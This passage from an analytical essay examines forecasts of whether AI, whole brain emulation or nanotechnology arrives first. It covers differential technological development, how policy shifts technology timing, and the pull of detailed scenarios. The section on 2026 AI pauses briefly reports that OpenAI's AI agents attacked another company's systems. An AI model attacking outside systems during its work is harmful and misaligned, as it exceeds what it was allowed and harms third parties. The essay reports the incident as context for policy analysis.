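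He supported speeding up emulation only if this made emulation more likely to come first, synthetic AI less likely, and neuromorphic AI no more likely than before. In the race described above, suppose probes raise emulation's yearly chance from 2 to 6 per cent and neuromorphic AI's from 4 to 5 per cent. The probability of coming first is then 40 per cent for emulation, 33 per cent for neuromorphic AI and 27 per cent for synthetic AI, which meets his condition. The condition would fail if neuromorphic AI's yearly chance rose above about 6.7 per cent.

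Sandberg and Bostrom had proposed doing without such probes by combining scans of dead tissue with laboratory experiments on neurons and refining the models until they were good enough. Eth strongly doubted that this would provide enough detail. The fly-brain model that reproduced simple behaviour without such measurements is some evidence against his view, but results from a fly are weak evidence about the human cortex.

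Eth also argued that neuromorphic AI and emulation would probably arrive close together because they have much in common. Speeding up emulation by a few years would then probably change which of the two came first, while speeding up neuromorphic AI by a similar amount would be less likely to put it ahead of synthetic AI. This is in tension with the rest of his case, because if emulation needs probes that don't yet exist and neuromorphic AI doesn't need them, the two could arrive decades apart, and speeding up emulation by a few years would rarely close the gap.

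### Expected and preferred orders

The argument for developing emulation first is mostly about safety. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reported an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit. The vast majority believed that emulation would allow a safer route to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability in all areas). Eth took the same view, arguing that an emulation would inherit human values such as compassion, that psychologists already know something about spotting antisocial people, and that emulated researchers could think much faster than other people while they worked out how to build synthetic AI safely.

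Bostrom's main worry about developing brain emulation first was that people would still have to face synthetic AI later. For example, if synthetic AI carried a 30 per cent risk when developed first, and emulation carried a 10 per cent risk, starting with emulation would be safer overall only if it reduced the later risk from AI to below about 22 per cent. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, explains that emulation would probably make the first transition safer, but that the total effect is unclear once the second transition is included.

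The main participants' expectations and preferences were:

| Writer or group | Order expected | Order preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler | Design software before complex nanosystems | An early start on nanotechnology research, to leave time to prepare |
| Hall | AI about 2019, nanotechnology about 2029 | Suggested that well-built AI could act as an "adult" among people with dangerous technology |
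| Yudkowsky | AI before a safely upgraded emulation | Friendly AI before nanotechnology |
| Bostrom | No settled view on the first route to human-level AI, but neuromorphic AI probably before emulation | More capable humans first, and synthetic rather than neuromorphic AI |
| 2011 workshop | Neuromorphic AI probably before emulation | No speeding up of emulation technology |
| Eth | No dates, but emulation unlikely without neural probes | Emulation, then synthetic AI |

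Only Hall gave both an order and dates for AI and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky and Eth each hoped for a particular order, which is easy to misread as a forecast. Eth could prefer that brain emulation come first and still think it unlikely, and Yudkowsky warned that people should find out whether an option is possible before becoming attached to it.

### The arguments and events up to late 2026

AI that can do nearly any intellectual work will very probably arrive before human brain emulation or molecular nanotechnology. People dispute whether AI has already reached that point, but it does a large part of some skilled jobs, including programming. Nobody has emulated a human brain or built molecular nanotechnology, and human brain emulation still seems decades away to many specialists.

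Hall's order therefore looks right, although his date for AI was too early. In 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 could write plausible paragraphs, but no AI system could do most office jobs. His date for nanotechnology is still three years away.

Yudkowsky's claim that more computing power reduces the need for theory has held up well. Developers improved language models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data with more computing power, and they still have no general theory of why the models are so capable. The computing power came from ordinary chips, however, rather than the nanocomputers in Yudkowsky's argument. Bostrom made a similar point about brute force, using genetic algorithms as his example.

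Experiments run much faster in software than in living tissue, which also correctly suggested that AI would come first. Yudkowsky feared that improving human intelligence through biology would take too long, partly because regulators might not approve experiments on people. But he was comparing AI with human enhancement, and participants in the wider dispute gave little attention to the speed of experiments.

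The claim that nobody can schedule insight has held up less well. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI showed that a language model's prediction errors fell along a smooth curve as they increased its size, data and computing power. Developers could then plan part of their progress by budgeting for larger models. The claim wasn't entirely wrong, because they still depended on unscheduled ideas such as the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

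Some properties had little to do with which technology would come first. Bostrom and Eth argued that synthetic AI would eventually become more powerful than emulations, which matters for the long-term risk but doesn't show which will exist first. The same is true of what friendly AI could achieve with molecular nanotechnology. Emulation needs little theory, which was relevant to the order, but missing theory is only one possible cause of delay, and the focus on it distracted forecasters from the difficulty of measuring a living brain.

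Bostrom's claim that pursuing brain emulation could lead to neuromorphic AI first is harder to judge. Today's AI uses neural networks, which descend from a 1943 model of nerve cells, so it could be called neuromorphic, and by that definition neuromorphic AI is arriving before emulation. But it didn't come from a push to emulate brains, and its developers took little from detailed maps of the cortex. AI's recent influence on neuroscience has been easier to see, as AI software helps neuroscientists trace neurons.

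The most important omission was large-scale training on text. Developers found that a network trained on billions of web pages to predict the next piece of text acquired a wide range of abilities. Eth listed hardware and AI research as apparently sufficient for synthetic AI, with no separate entry for data. In his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, Yudkowsky discussed the internet as extra hardware that an already competent AI might take over, but did not consider that an AI might learn from its contents.

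The idea that predicting text well requires intelligence was available at the time. It is the theory behind the Hutter Prize, which since 2006 has paid people to compress text from Wikipedia more tightly. But text prediction did not become a separate route in this dispute, and few people seem to have foreseen how far it would go. Yudkowsky and Soares claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that most computer scientists in 2015 would have put conversation at ChatGPT's level thirty to fifty years away, but ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Their claim is a recollection of expert opinion, though, and people tend to remember surprises as larger than they were.

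Training on text also weakens one of Eth's reasons for wanting emulation first. He thought it would be extremely hard to specify values such as fairness in a form that synthetic AI could understand. Language models can now discuss fairness in detail, which is progress on that problem. But developers have not necessarily solved the problem Bostrom had already pointed out, that an AI might understand what people want and not be motivated to do it.

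Hall's account of funding also missed that near-term applications would later help pay for larger AI models. He thought that such applications had drawn researchers away from the original goals of both fields. They brought in money for AI because customers would buy a system that could do only part of a job, whereas a partial brain emulation is much harder to sell.

AI's lead also seems to have weakened the argument for promoting emulation. *Superintelligence 27* lists a small expected gap between emulation and AI as one of the conditions that favour promoting emulation, and that gap now looks large. The Foresight Institute still held a workshop in 2023 on whether researchers could speed emulation up enough to matter.

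### Why one outcome cannot validate a method

Even if AI comes first, one correct forecast is only weak evidence that the method behind it is good. A random guess about which of three technologies will come first is right a third of the time. Suppose a good method is right 70 per cent of the time. One success is then 2.1 times as likely with the good method as with guessing, so an observer who started with even odds between the two should become about 68 per cent confident that the method is good. Four successes in a row would raise that to 95 per cent, but even a good method would get four in a row only about a quarter of the time.

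A forecast can also come true for the wrong reason. Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level in 2029 and expected this to come from learning how the brain works, but progress has come mainly from training on text. If AI does reach human level that year, the correct date would not show that forecasters can extrapolate brain science.

Hall relied on intuition and Yudkowsky on the prerequisites of emulation, but both expected AI to arrive before the technology each compared it with. If AI arrives first, that will support both methods equally, unless someone also checks whether the steps in each forecaster's reasoning came true.

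Their agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be, because many people in this dispute attended the same meetings and read one another's work. One participant in the online discussion of the 2011 workshop estimated that researchers at the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute and a few others had spent thousands of hours discussing strategy. A shared assumption could easily have led several of them to the same answer. A fair test of their methods would need forecasts of many different groups of technologies, recorded before anyone knew the results.

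## How far decisions change the order

People decide how much to spend on AI, brain emulation and molecular nanotechnology, and governments can subsidise one and forbid another. If such decisions can reverse the order in which these technologies arrive, a forecaster has to predict the decisions too. People who compare the technologies usually predict the order based on the technologies alone, assuming that the one that has the fewest obstacles or improves fastest comes first.

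### What people will eventually build

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". Because of that condition, his technological completion conjecture is weaker than the claim that technology advances whatever anyone decides, which someone might use to defend a fixed order.

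He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A possible technology might be so difficult that even endless effort would not produce it, or people might keep doing research and still never develop the only technology that provides some capability. The conjecture implies that neglect is only temporary, because either people reach the same capability by another route, or better instruments and understanding eventually make the neglected route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

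None of this determines when technologies arrive or in what order. Bostrom accepts that research funding can bring some capabilities sooner, and that the order may affect the results for humanity. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, takes the conjecture to deny only that early choices limit what people can do in the long run. He considers the order of many technologies "highly contingent" because they develop slowly and independently. For example, he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas.

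Suppose, as before, that technology A has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year and technology B a 3 per cent chance. If new laws cut A's yearly chance to 1 per cent, both will still arrive eventually, but A's chance of being first falls from 62.5 to 25 per cent. A forecaster can therefore accept the conjecture and still have no reason to think one order more likely than another.

The conjecture is also about capabilities rather than particular devices. Relays, vacuum tubes and transistors can all do the switching in a computer. People might never build brain emulation if they could get everything they wanted from it by other means, and the conjecture could still be true.

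### Differential technological development

Bostrom had already argued that people should try to influence the order. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he reasons as follows:

1. Nobody can make a ban completely watertight if a technology has large commercial potential and doesn't need rare materials or large factories.
2. For some technologies, such as destructive machines that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal.
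3. People can still affect how fast technologies develop, and perhaps their sequence.
4. They should therefore slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of others.

He called this differential technological development. In nanotechnology, it would mean deploying defences before many independent powers had offensive weapons. In biotechnology, it would mean promoting vaccines and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

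Sandberg later developed the idea with Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues in *Differential technology development* (2022). The paper focuses on relative timing. It recommends delaying or halting technologies that increase a risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it: defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes. For example, carbon capture makes a fossil-fuel power station less harmful, while solar panels can replace the station. The team published a peer-reviewed version in 2024 as *Risk-sensitive innovation*. Both versions reach the modest conclusion that people can sometimes predict a technology's effects and change its timing.

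The abstract of the 2022 working paper *Differential technology development* adds that the approach may be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology. By then the order of arrival is settled, so any benefit has to come from changing how widely people use each technology.

Changing when a technology arrives doesn't necessarily change the order of arrival. Open Philanthropy gives the example of advanced AI due in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing due in 2060. Speeding up AI would not affect the risks from the manufacturing technology, because AI would arrive first anyway. To reverse the order, someone would have to delay AI or speed up atomically precise manufacturing by more than ten years.

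A change of date can still matter when the order stays the same. Open Philanthropy took figures from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 19 per cent, including 5 percentage points from AI. It spread the other 14 points evenly over the years from 2015 and assumed that safe AI would end those risks. On these assumptions, bringing AI forward by five years would remove about 0.8 points of other risk, and so lower the total risk unless the hurry raised the risk from AI from 5 to more than about 5.8 per cent. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in the conference's estimates, and risks from future technologies are unlikely to be spread evenly.

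In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) doubts that people can reliably tell which technologies to speed up. A shield against nuclear missiles looks defensive but might make a country more willing to strike first. Brain–computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI or help governments control people. Even superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is hard to classify. In 2002, Bostrom wanted it developed early, partly because he thought it would speed up defences against nanotechnology, but Nielsen replies that it might help attackers more.

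These ambiguities concern which order would be safer, so they don't show that people can't change the order. But they do affect the forecast, because if some funders speed up a technology that others are trying to slow down, their efforts will partly cancel out.

### Solar power

Solar panels show how far policy can move a date. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) put the cost of a solar module at $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012, in 2015 dollars. They calculated how much each change in the panels and factories had contributed to the fall in cost, rather than only correlating cost with production. More efficient modules accounted for almost a quarter of the fall.

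They also grouped the changes by cause. Public and private research was the largest cause over the whole period, but after 2001 economies of scale became almost as important. A typical factory could make 13 megawatts of modules a year in 2001 and 1,000 megawatts in 2012. Government policies that enlarged the market played a key part, because higher sales gave companies a reason to do more research and build bigger factories. From 2000, for example, a German law guaranteed owners of new solar panels about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years, several times the market price of electricity.

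The experience curve gives a rough idea of how much the subsidies could have mattered. If each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20 per cent and production doubles every two years, the fall from $4.08 to $1.08 takes about 12 years, close to the 11 it actually took. If weaker demand had slowed the doubling to every five years, the fall would have taken about 30 years, until around 2031. If costs would have fallen with time anyway, as Moore's law implies, the subsidies mattered less.

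A delay of almost twenty years could have changed whether solar or nuclear power came first, depending on the threshold. Nuclear stations first produced 1,000 terawatt-hours in a year in the 1980s, and solar panels around 2021, but nuclear stations have never produced 3,000. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), solar generation grew from 256 terawatt-hours in 2015 to 2,778 in 2025. It grew by 30 per cent in 2025, and growth of just 8 per cent in 2026 would take it past 3,000. Solar will therefore almost certainly reach the higher threshold first, but it probably would not have done so without decades of support.

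Governments can speed up a technology more in an emergency. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project probably brought the atomic bomb forward by at least a decade. The plutonium bomb preceded the first nuclear electricity by only about six and a half years, so without the project the order might have been reversed. But nuclear power drew on the bomb project, so it would probably have come later too. Sandberg also warns that such projects are poor models for ordinary policy, because they arose from military rivalry and took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

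### Human cloning and nuclear power

In 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Nobody has yet shown that a cloned human baby exists. A forecaster in 1997 would reasonably have expected a cloned baby before a gene-edited one, because Scottish scientists announced that year the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell, and precise gene editing was still far off.

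Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after Dolly, but the bans may not explain the reversal. Chinese rules also forbade what He Jiankui did, and a court later sent him to prison. Sandberg thinks the restrictions on cloning succeeded simply because very few people wanted it. The danger must also have put people off. When Chinese scientists cloned monkeys by a similar method, they placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers and got two healthy infants. Low demand and the risk to the child might have delayed cloning for decades without any law, so the bans may have affected only its timing, if they had any effect.

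Sandberg finds that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority can enforce the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in private and have strong reasons to do so. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, but Nielsen objects that Bostrom dismissed imperfect bans too quickly. A ban can be worth having even if determined people get around it. It can also change the order in which technologies arrive, because a delay of a few years may let another technology arrive first.

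Nuclear power shows that opponents can delay a technology without getting it banned. Nielsen thinks it plausible that they stopped or considerably delayed some types of nuclear technology by making development too expensive. He concludes that public opinion can change a technology's commercial potential, so that potential is not a fixed property. This weakens any comparison that assumes costs depend only on engineering.

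Voters changed the order in Austria. The country built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but a narrow majority voted in 1978 against starting it. Austria now produces solar electricity and has never produced nuclear electricity, although nuclear power came first worldwide. A national decision changes the worldwide order only if other countries follow it or the country is far ahead of them.

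### The AI pauses of 2026

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its AI agents attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

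Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted more than separate pauses, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* he asked for a slowdown that would gain "an extra year or two".

The decisions of 2026 may have changed when AI arrives, but even the longer of these delays would hardly affect whether it comes before brain emulation. Suppose forecasters expect AI to arrive 40 years before emulation, and the standard deviation of the gap is 18 years. AI then has a 98.7 per cent chance of coming first. A two-year delay lowers this to 98.3 per cent, and a two-week pause makes no visible difference.

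Amodei's request makes more sense as an attempt to change a different order, the one in which powerful AI and the methods for keeping it safe arrive. The Effective Altruism Forum post *“Slower tech development” can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* explains that people who want a technology to arrive later may want the extra time because it makes a safeguard more likely to come first, and may not care about the date itself.

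The extra time helps only if work on the safeguard continues at its usual speed. Researchers who study the safety of the most capable models need access to them, so a broad pause can slow their work too.

### Competition and short delays

Critics of such pauses argue that competition restores the original order. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how developers hurry to deploy a risky technology because they know a rival may gain the benefits of going first if they wait. While OpenAI was holding back in September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon.

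A technology arrives when the first developer succeeds, so stopping one of several similar developers delays it only slightly. Suppose five laboratories all expect to succeed in the same year, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of two years. If one of them gives up, the expected date of the first success is delayed by about three months. If all five pause for a year, it is delayed by a year. One laboratory's pause causes a longer delay if that laboratory is well ahead of the others.

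Having more developers also makes a mistake more likely. If each of twenty laboratories has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous technology is safe to build, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will build it. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic makes beneficial technologies more likely to be built, because a safeguard needs only one willing funder.

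The argument that competition prevents decisions from changing the order is strong when many developers want the same technology. It is much weaker for human cloning, which few people want, and for early solar power, where much of the demand came from governments. Even for AI, it mainly shows that a pause by one company will cause only a short delay, and a short delay can still change which of two technologies arrives first if they are close together.

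If *D* is the expected gap between two arrival dates and *s* is its standard deviation, a short delay of *δ* years to the leading technology changes the probability of the order by about

*δ* × *φ*(*D*/*s*)/*s*

where *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve. The effect is greatest when the expected gap is zero. Suppose powerful AI and its safeguard are due in the same year and the gap has a standard deviation of four years. The safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. A three-month delay to AI raises this to about 53 per cent, and a two-year delay raises it to 69 per cent, even though two years is only half the standard deviation. Nobody could show afterwards that the delay had made the difference, because the safeguard might have come first anyway.

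### Forecasts that move money

A published forecast can also change what it predicts. Investors who believe a technology is near may put money into it. Developers can then hire more people and buy more equipment, so the technology arrives sooner than it would have without the forecast.

Suppose a technology will arrive in 2060 with its present funding. Investors will pay for a much larger programme if they expect the technology before 2045, and the extra money would bring it forward to 2042. A respected forecaster could publish either 2042 or 2060 and be right, because investors would act on the forecast. If a rival technology is due in 2050, the choice of forecast also determines which of the two arrives first, even though their properties are the same in both cases.

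Chips improved steadily partly because companies tried to keep to a forecast, Moore's law. From the 1990s, American chipmakers published shared roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips would require and when. Equipment suppliers worked towards those dates, since a machine that came late might miss a whole generation of factories. OpenAI's 2020 finding that language models improved predictably with size similarly gave developers a reason to pay for larger ones.

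A warning can turn out wrong because people believed it. If a forecaster predicts that a dangerous technology will arrive in 2040 and its safeguard in 2045, funders may respond by spending enough on the safeguard to finish it by 2038. Scoring forecasts only by whether they came true will underrate this forecaster, and may give too much credit to one whose optimism attracted the money that made the forecast come true.

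Money can speed up only the steps that depend on it. A confident forecast of brain emulation might lead funders to buy more microscopes, but if progress depends on a discovery about how neurons work, the extra microscopes may not bring the date forward. Forecasts probably have the most influence when developers already know what to build and mainly need customers or capital, as solar manufacturers did in 2000.

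## The difference between a plausible scenario and a probable one

A scenario can be plausible without being likely, so the last step of the inference can fail even if the forecaster has the order of arrival right, knows how the first technology will affect the others, and has allowed for what funders and governments might decide.

### Possible, consistent, plausible and probable

A scenario is possible if nothing we know rules it out. It is consistent if all its parts can be true together, and cross-impact methods test this with a matrix. These are weak requirements. Engineers could give up electronic computers in 2040 and return to mechanical ones, and a careful writer could make that scenario consistent, but nothing suggests that anyone would want to do this.

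Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, call a scenario plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable". They distinguish plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability.

A plausible scenario can easily be confused with a desirable one. *Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes NanoFutures, an Arizona State University project that set out to develop plausible visions of a future with nanotechnology, find out which ones the public preferred, and use those preferences to refine the visions. This is a sensible way to discuss what people want from a technology, but a reader can't assume that the visions people liked best have the most evidence behind them.

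A plausible scenario can have a low probability. Twenty mutually exclusive scenarios can all be plausible, but their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so their average probability is at most 5 per cent.

According to *Understanding “plausibility”* (2019), people treat plausibility as a necessary but not sufficient test of a scenario, yet they do not agree on what the word means or how to measure it. The paper describes two roles for plausibility, limiting which scenarios a group will consider and helping the group think about futures it might otherwise ignore. A strict standard of evidence suits the first role but can undermine the second. For example, in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". The evidence at the time supported him, but chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission five years later.

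In *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, Schmidt-Scheele (2020) studied how people who use scenarios judge their plausibility. She developed hypotheses from philosophy of science, cognitive psychology, narrative theory and linguistics, and tested some of them in an experiment. She explains how these judgements vary with the method used to build the scenario. Two groups could therefore disagree about the same future because one had read a story and the other a table of factors.

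Scenarios about several technologies raise a further difficulty, which Nordmann calls "plausibility squared" in *(Im)Plausibility2*. To judge whether people would use cheap brain emulations as office workers, a reader has to imagine a world that already has them and then decide what would be plausible there. The reader has no experience of that world, which is itself only assumed to be plausible.

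### Whether planners need probabilities

The main argument for relying on plausibility is that nobody has good probabilities for events such as the arrival of molecular nanotechnology. There is no long record of similar cases to count, and a figure like 23 per cent would look far more precise than the reasoning behind it. Managers given three scenarios with probabilities may also plan for the most likely one and ignore the others, although the point of writing three was to prepare for all of them.

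The oil company Shell had another reason for leaving probabilities out of its scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s. Probabilities have to be assigned to every outcome on a complete list, and Shell's planners didn't believe anyone could write such a list for the distant future.

The economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed measuring how surprised a person would be if an event happened, which avoids this problem. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a planner can add a tenth scenario without changing the ratings of the other nine. Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* recommends this measure as a basis for judging scenarios by plausibility.

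In Shackle's theory, a chain of events is only as surprising as its most surprising link, so a story made of ten unsurprising steps is itself unsurprising. But if each step has a 90 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has a probability of only 35 per cent. Surprise therefore describes well how plausible a story feels to a reader, but not how likely it is to come true.

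Critics of a purely qualitative approach argue that it still involves judgements of likelihood. Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022), in *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, reviewed existing definitions and concluded that plausibility combines how likely an event is with how good the knowledge behind that judgement is. They recommend reporting a range of probabilities and a separate assessment of the knowledge. Glette-Iversen (2024), in *Contributions to Risk Analysis*, repeats that using the term prudently requires some precision about both likelihood and knowledge.

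Estimating a scenario's probability, even roughly, seems useful, at least when someone has to act on the scenario. If a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent a loss of $500 million in that scenario, it is worth buying on average when the probability is above 2 per cent. Planners who put the probability somewhere between 5 and 20 per cent can therefore buy it without settling on an exact figure. If they have agreed only that the scenario is plausible, one may mean 1 per cent and another 30, and they won't notice that they disagree.

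Using a range also addresses much of the complaint about false precision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the requirement that a person's beliefs fit a single exact probability function as "quite an unrealistic idealisation". It cites the mathematician George Boole, who had similar doubts in 1854. But a range doesn't address Shell's objection, because a forecaster who uses ranges can still leave an outcome off the list.

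Some scenario researchers think the plausibility and probability camps have exaggerated their differences. In *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, Ramirez and Selin (2014) hope to dissolve some of the field's "infertile distinctions", though they call their findings tentative. A group could reasonably start with plausibility while collecting ideas, then use probabilities to choose between those ideas.

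### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

Take a scenario with three steps. Technology A arrives first, which has a probability of 0.7. A then speeds up technology B within ten years, which has a probability of 0.5 if A did arrive first. Finally, people use B in the way the scenario describes, with a probability of 0.4 if the first two steps have happened. The probability of the whole scenario is

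0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14

Each step looks reasonable, but the scenario has an 86 per cent chance of failing somewhere:

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| A does not arrive first | 30% |
| A arrives first but does not speed up B within ten years | 35% |
| A speeds up B, but people use B differently | 21% |
| Everything happens as described | 14% |

The multiplication doesn't assume that the steps are independent, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. If the writer adds five more details, each with an 80 per cent chance given everything before it, the scenario's probability falls below 5 per cent. Turchin and Batin also point out in their textbook on futurology that added detail makes a scenario less likely.

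This follows from the conjunction rule, which states that two events can't happen together more often than either one happens. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that the rule also holds in several alternatives to ordinary probability, including possibility theory, so a writer can't avoid it by declining to use probabilities. In some of these systems an extra detail may leave a scenario just as credible, but in none of them can it make the scenario more credible.

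A forecaster who isn't sure of the three numbers can give ranges instead. If the first probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, the second between 0.3 and 0.7, and the third between 0.2 and 0.6, the scenario's probability is between about 4 and 34 per cent. Even the top of that range is below one half, so the scenario is more likely to fail than to come true.

Writers sometimes reply that they never meant the details literally and that a similar future would count. That is a fair defence if they say in advance what counts as similar. Without the claim about how people use B, the scenario has a probability of 35 per cent, but readers should then treat the uses it describes only as illustrations.

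### Why detail makes a scenario more convincing

People often judge a detailed story more probable than the same story with less detail. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described a fictional woman called Linda as 31, outspoken, very bright, and deeply concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 per cent chose it. The description fits a feminist but not a bank teller, so the extra detail makes the second answer a better match for Linda.

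Statistical training made little difference when students ranked eight statements about Linda. Among doctoral students in decision science, 85 per cent ranked her being a feminist bank teller as more likely than her being a bank teller, compared with 89 per cent of students who knew no statistics. Tversky and Kahneman then tried to make the mistake obvious. When they added that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, 57 per cent of 75 students still rated the combination as more likely. When 60 students had to choose which statement to bet on, 56 per cent chose the combination. The share making the mistake fell to 36 per cent among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses and rated just the two statements.

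People who knew the subject made the same mistake. Practising physicians read about a patient with a blood clot in her lung and ranked her possible symptoms by probability. They tended to rank partial paralysis together with shortness of breath above partial paralysis, because shortness of breath is typical of the condition. Across five problems of this kind, an average of 91 per cent judged a combination of symptoms more probable than one of the symptoms in it. Nearly all of them confirmed afterwards that they hadn't assumed a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

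In July 1982, at the Second International Congress on Forecasting, Tversky and Kahneman ran the experiment closest to technology forecasting. They split 115 participants, many of whom had used scenarios in their work, into two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would completely suspend relations, both in 1983. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. Adding an event therefore made the scenario seem more than three times as likely.

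The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* notes that each group saw only one of the two statements, so nobody could have read the shorter one as meaning a suspension without an invasion. It then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

Because separate groups made the two estimates, it also follows that no individual forecaster contradicted himself. People who saw only the suspension may not have thought of anything that could cause one, and the mention of Poland supplied a cause. Writing scenarios can help in this way, by revealing a route to an event that a forecaster had overlooked. But the forecaster should then raise the estimate for the event itself. Anyone who gives the invasion and suspension together 0.47 per cent has to give the suspension at least that much.

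Psychologists have argued about these results ever since. Some critics think participants took "probable" to mean something like "believable". Others think participants assumed, as people would in ordinary conversation, that "bank teller" meant a bank teller who wasn't a feminist. If the first explanation is right, many participants were judging plausibility, and perhaps judging it well. But a forecaster who did the same would still be giving a high rating for plausibility when asked for a probability.

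Tversky and Kahneman had tried to meet both objections with an experiment that had no character sketch to misread and whose instructions did not mention probability. They asked 260 students to bet on one of three sequences of colours from repeated rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One sequence was another with a green added at the start, so it could come up only if the shorter one did too. Among the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence.

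Gerd Gigerenzer, the most persistent critic, argued that many such errors could be "made to disappear" if researchers asked about frequencies, for example how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers. Tversky and Kahneman had themselves reported in 1983 that asking about frequencies makes the error far less common. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins reviews the 1996 exchange between the two sides and is sympathetic to Gigerenzer's own research programme, but much less so to his attempt to discredit the earlier findings.

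In 2001 Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman published experiments they had run together to settle part of the dispute. Using frequencies alone did not remove the effect, but clearer wording did once they had also removed the irrelevant statements from the list. In 2021 Subramanya Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated some of this work with more than a thousand people and found the effect for Linda but not for another fictional character, James. So the effect is real but depends on the material. Technology scenarios seem likely to produce it, because their writers choose details that fit together and give each event a cause. A forecaster can use Gigerenzer's remedy by imagining 100 futures and counting how many are left after each step.

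### What the comparison leaves out

A ranking of three technologies gives no information about a fourth. Suppose a forecaster in 1990 had compared ordinary light bulbs, halogen bulbs and compact fluorescent lamps to predict how people would light their homes in 2020. The right answer was white LEDs, which became practical only after Shuji Nakamura, an engineer in Japan, announced a bright blue LED in 1993. Similarly, training on huge amounts of text was not among the options compared in the dispute over AI, emulation and nanotechnology.

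Forecasters can make room for such cases with an "other" option. Suppose they have given A, B and C probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent of arriving first, and then decide that there is a 30 per cent chance that something else will beat all three:

| First to arrive | Three options only | "Other" takes an equal share from each | "Other" takes mostly from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 35% | 25% |
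| B | 30% | 21% | 27% |
| C | 20% | 14% | 18% |
| Other | – | 30% | 30% |

If the 30 per cent comes from all three in proportion, A is still the most likely to lead, but its chance is only about one in three, and an unnamed technology is second. In the last column, the order of the listed technologies changes too, which could happen if the missing technology relied on the same cheap chips as A but needed fewer of them. It would then displace A in many of the futures where A would otherwise have led, while B's chance would fall only slightly.

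People tend to assign too little probability to "other". In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. With the full diagram, people attributed about 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". The researchers then removed several major causes from the diagram. "Other" should have risen to about 47 per cent, but people raised it only to 14. Experienced mechanics did much the same. Nobody can know the right figure for future technologies, and 30 per cent is only an illustration, but the experiment suggests that a forecaster's first guess will be too low.

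The technologies could also all fail to arrive in time to matter. If A, B and C have independent chances of 50, 30 and 20 per cent of arriving by 2050, the chance that none of them does is 28 per cent (0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8). A ranking by order of arrival doesn't show this, because it always puts one of the three first.

We can forecast a technology correctly and still not know how people will respond to it. Cash machines did the work of bank tellers, and according to the economist James Bessen, the average urban branch in the United States went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43 per cent over the same period. On these figures, the total number of tellers in them fell by only about 7 per cent, compared with 35 per cent per branch.

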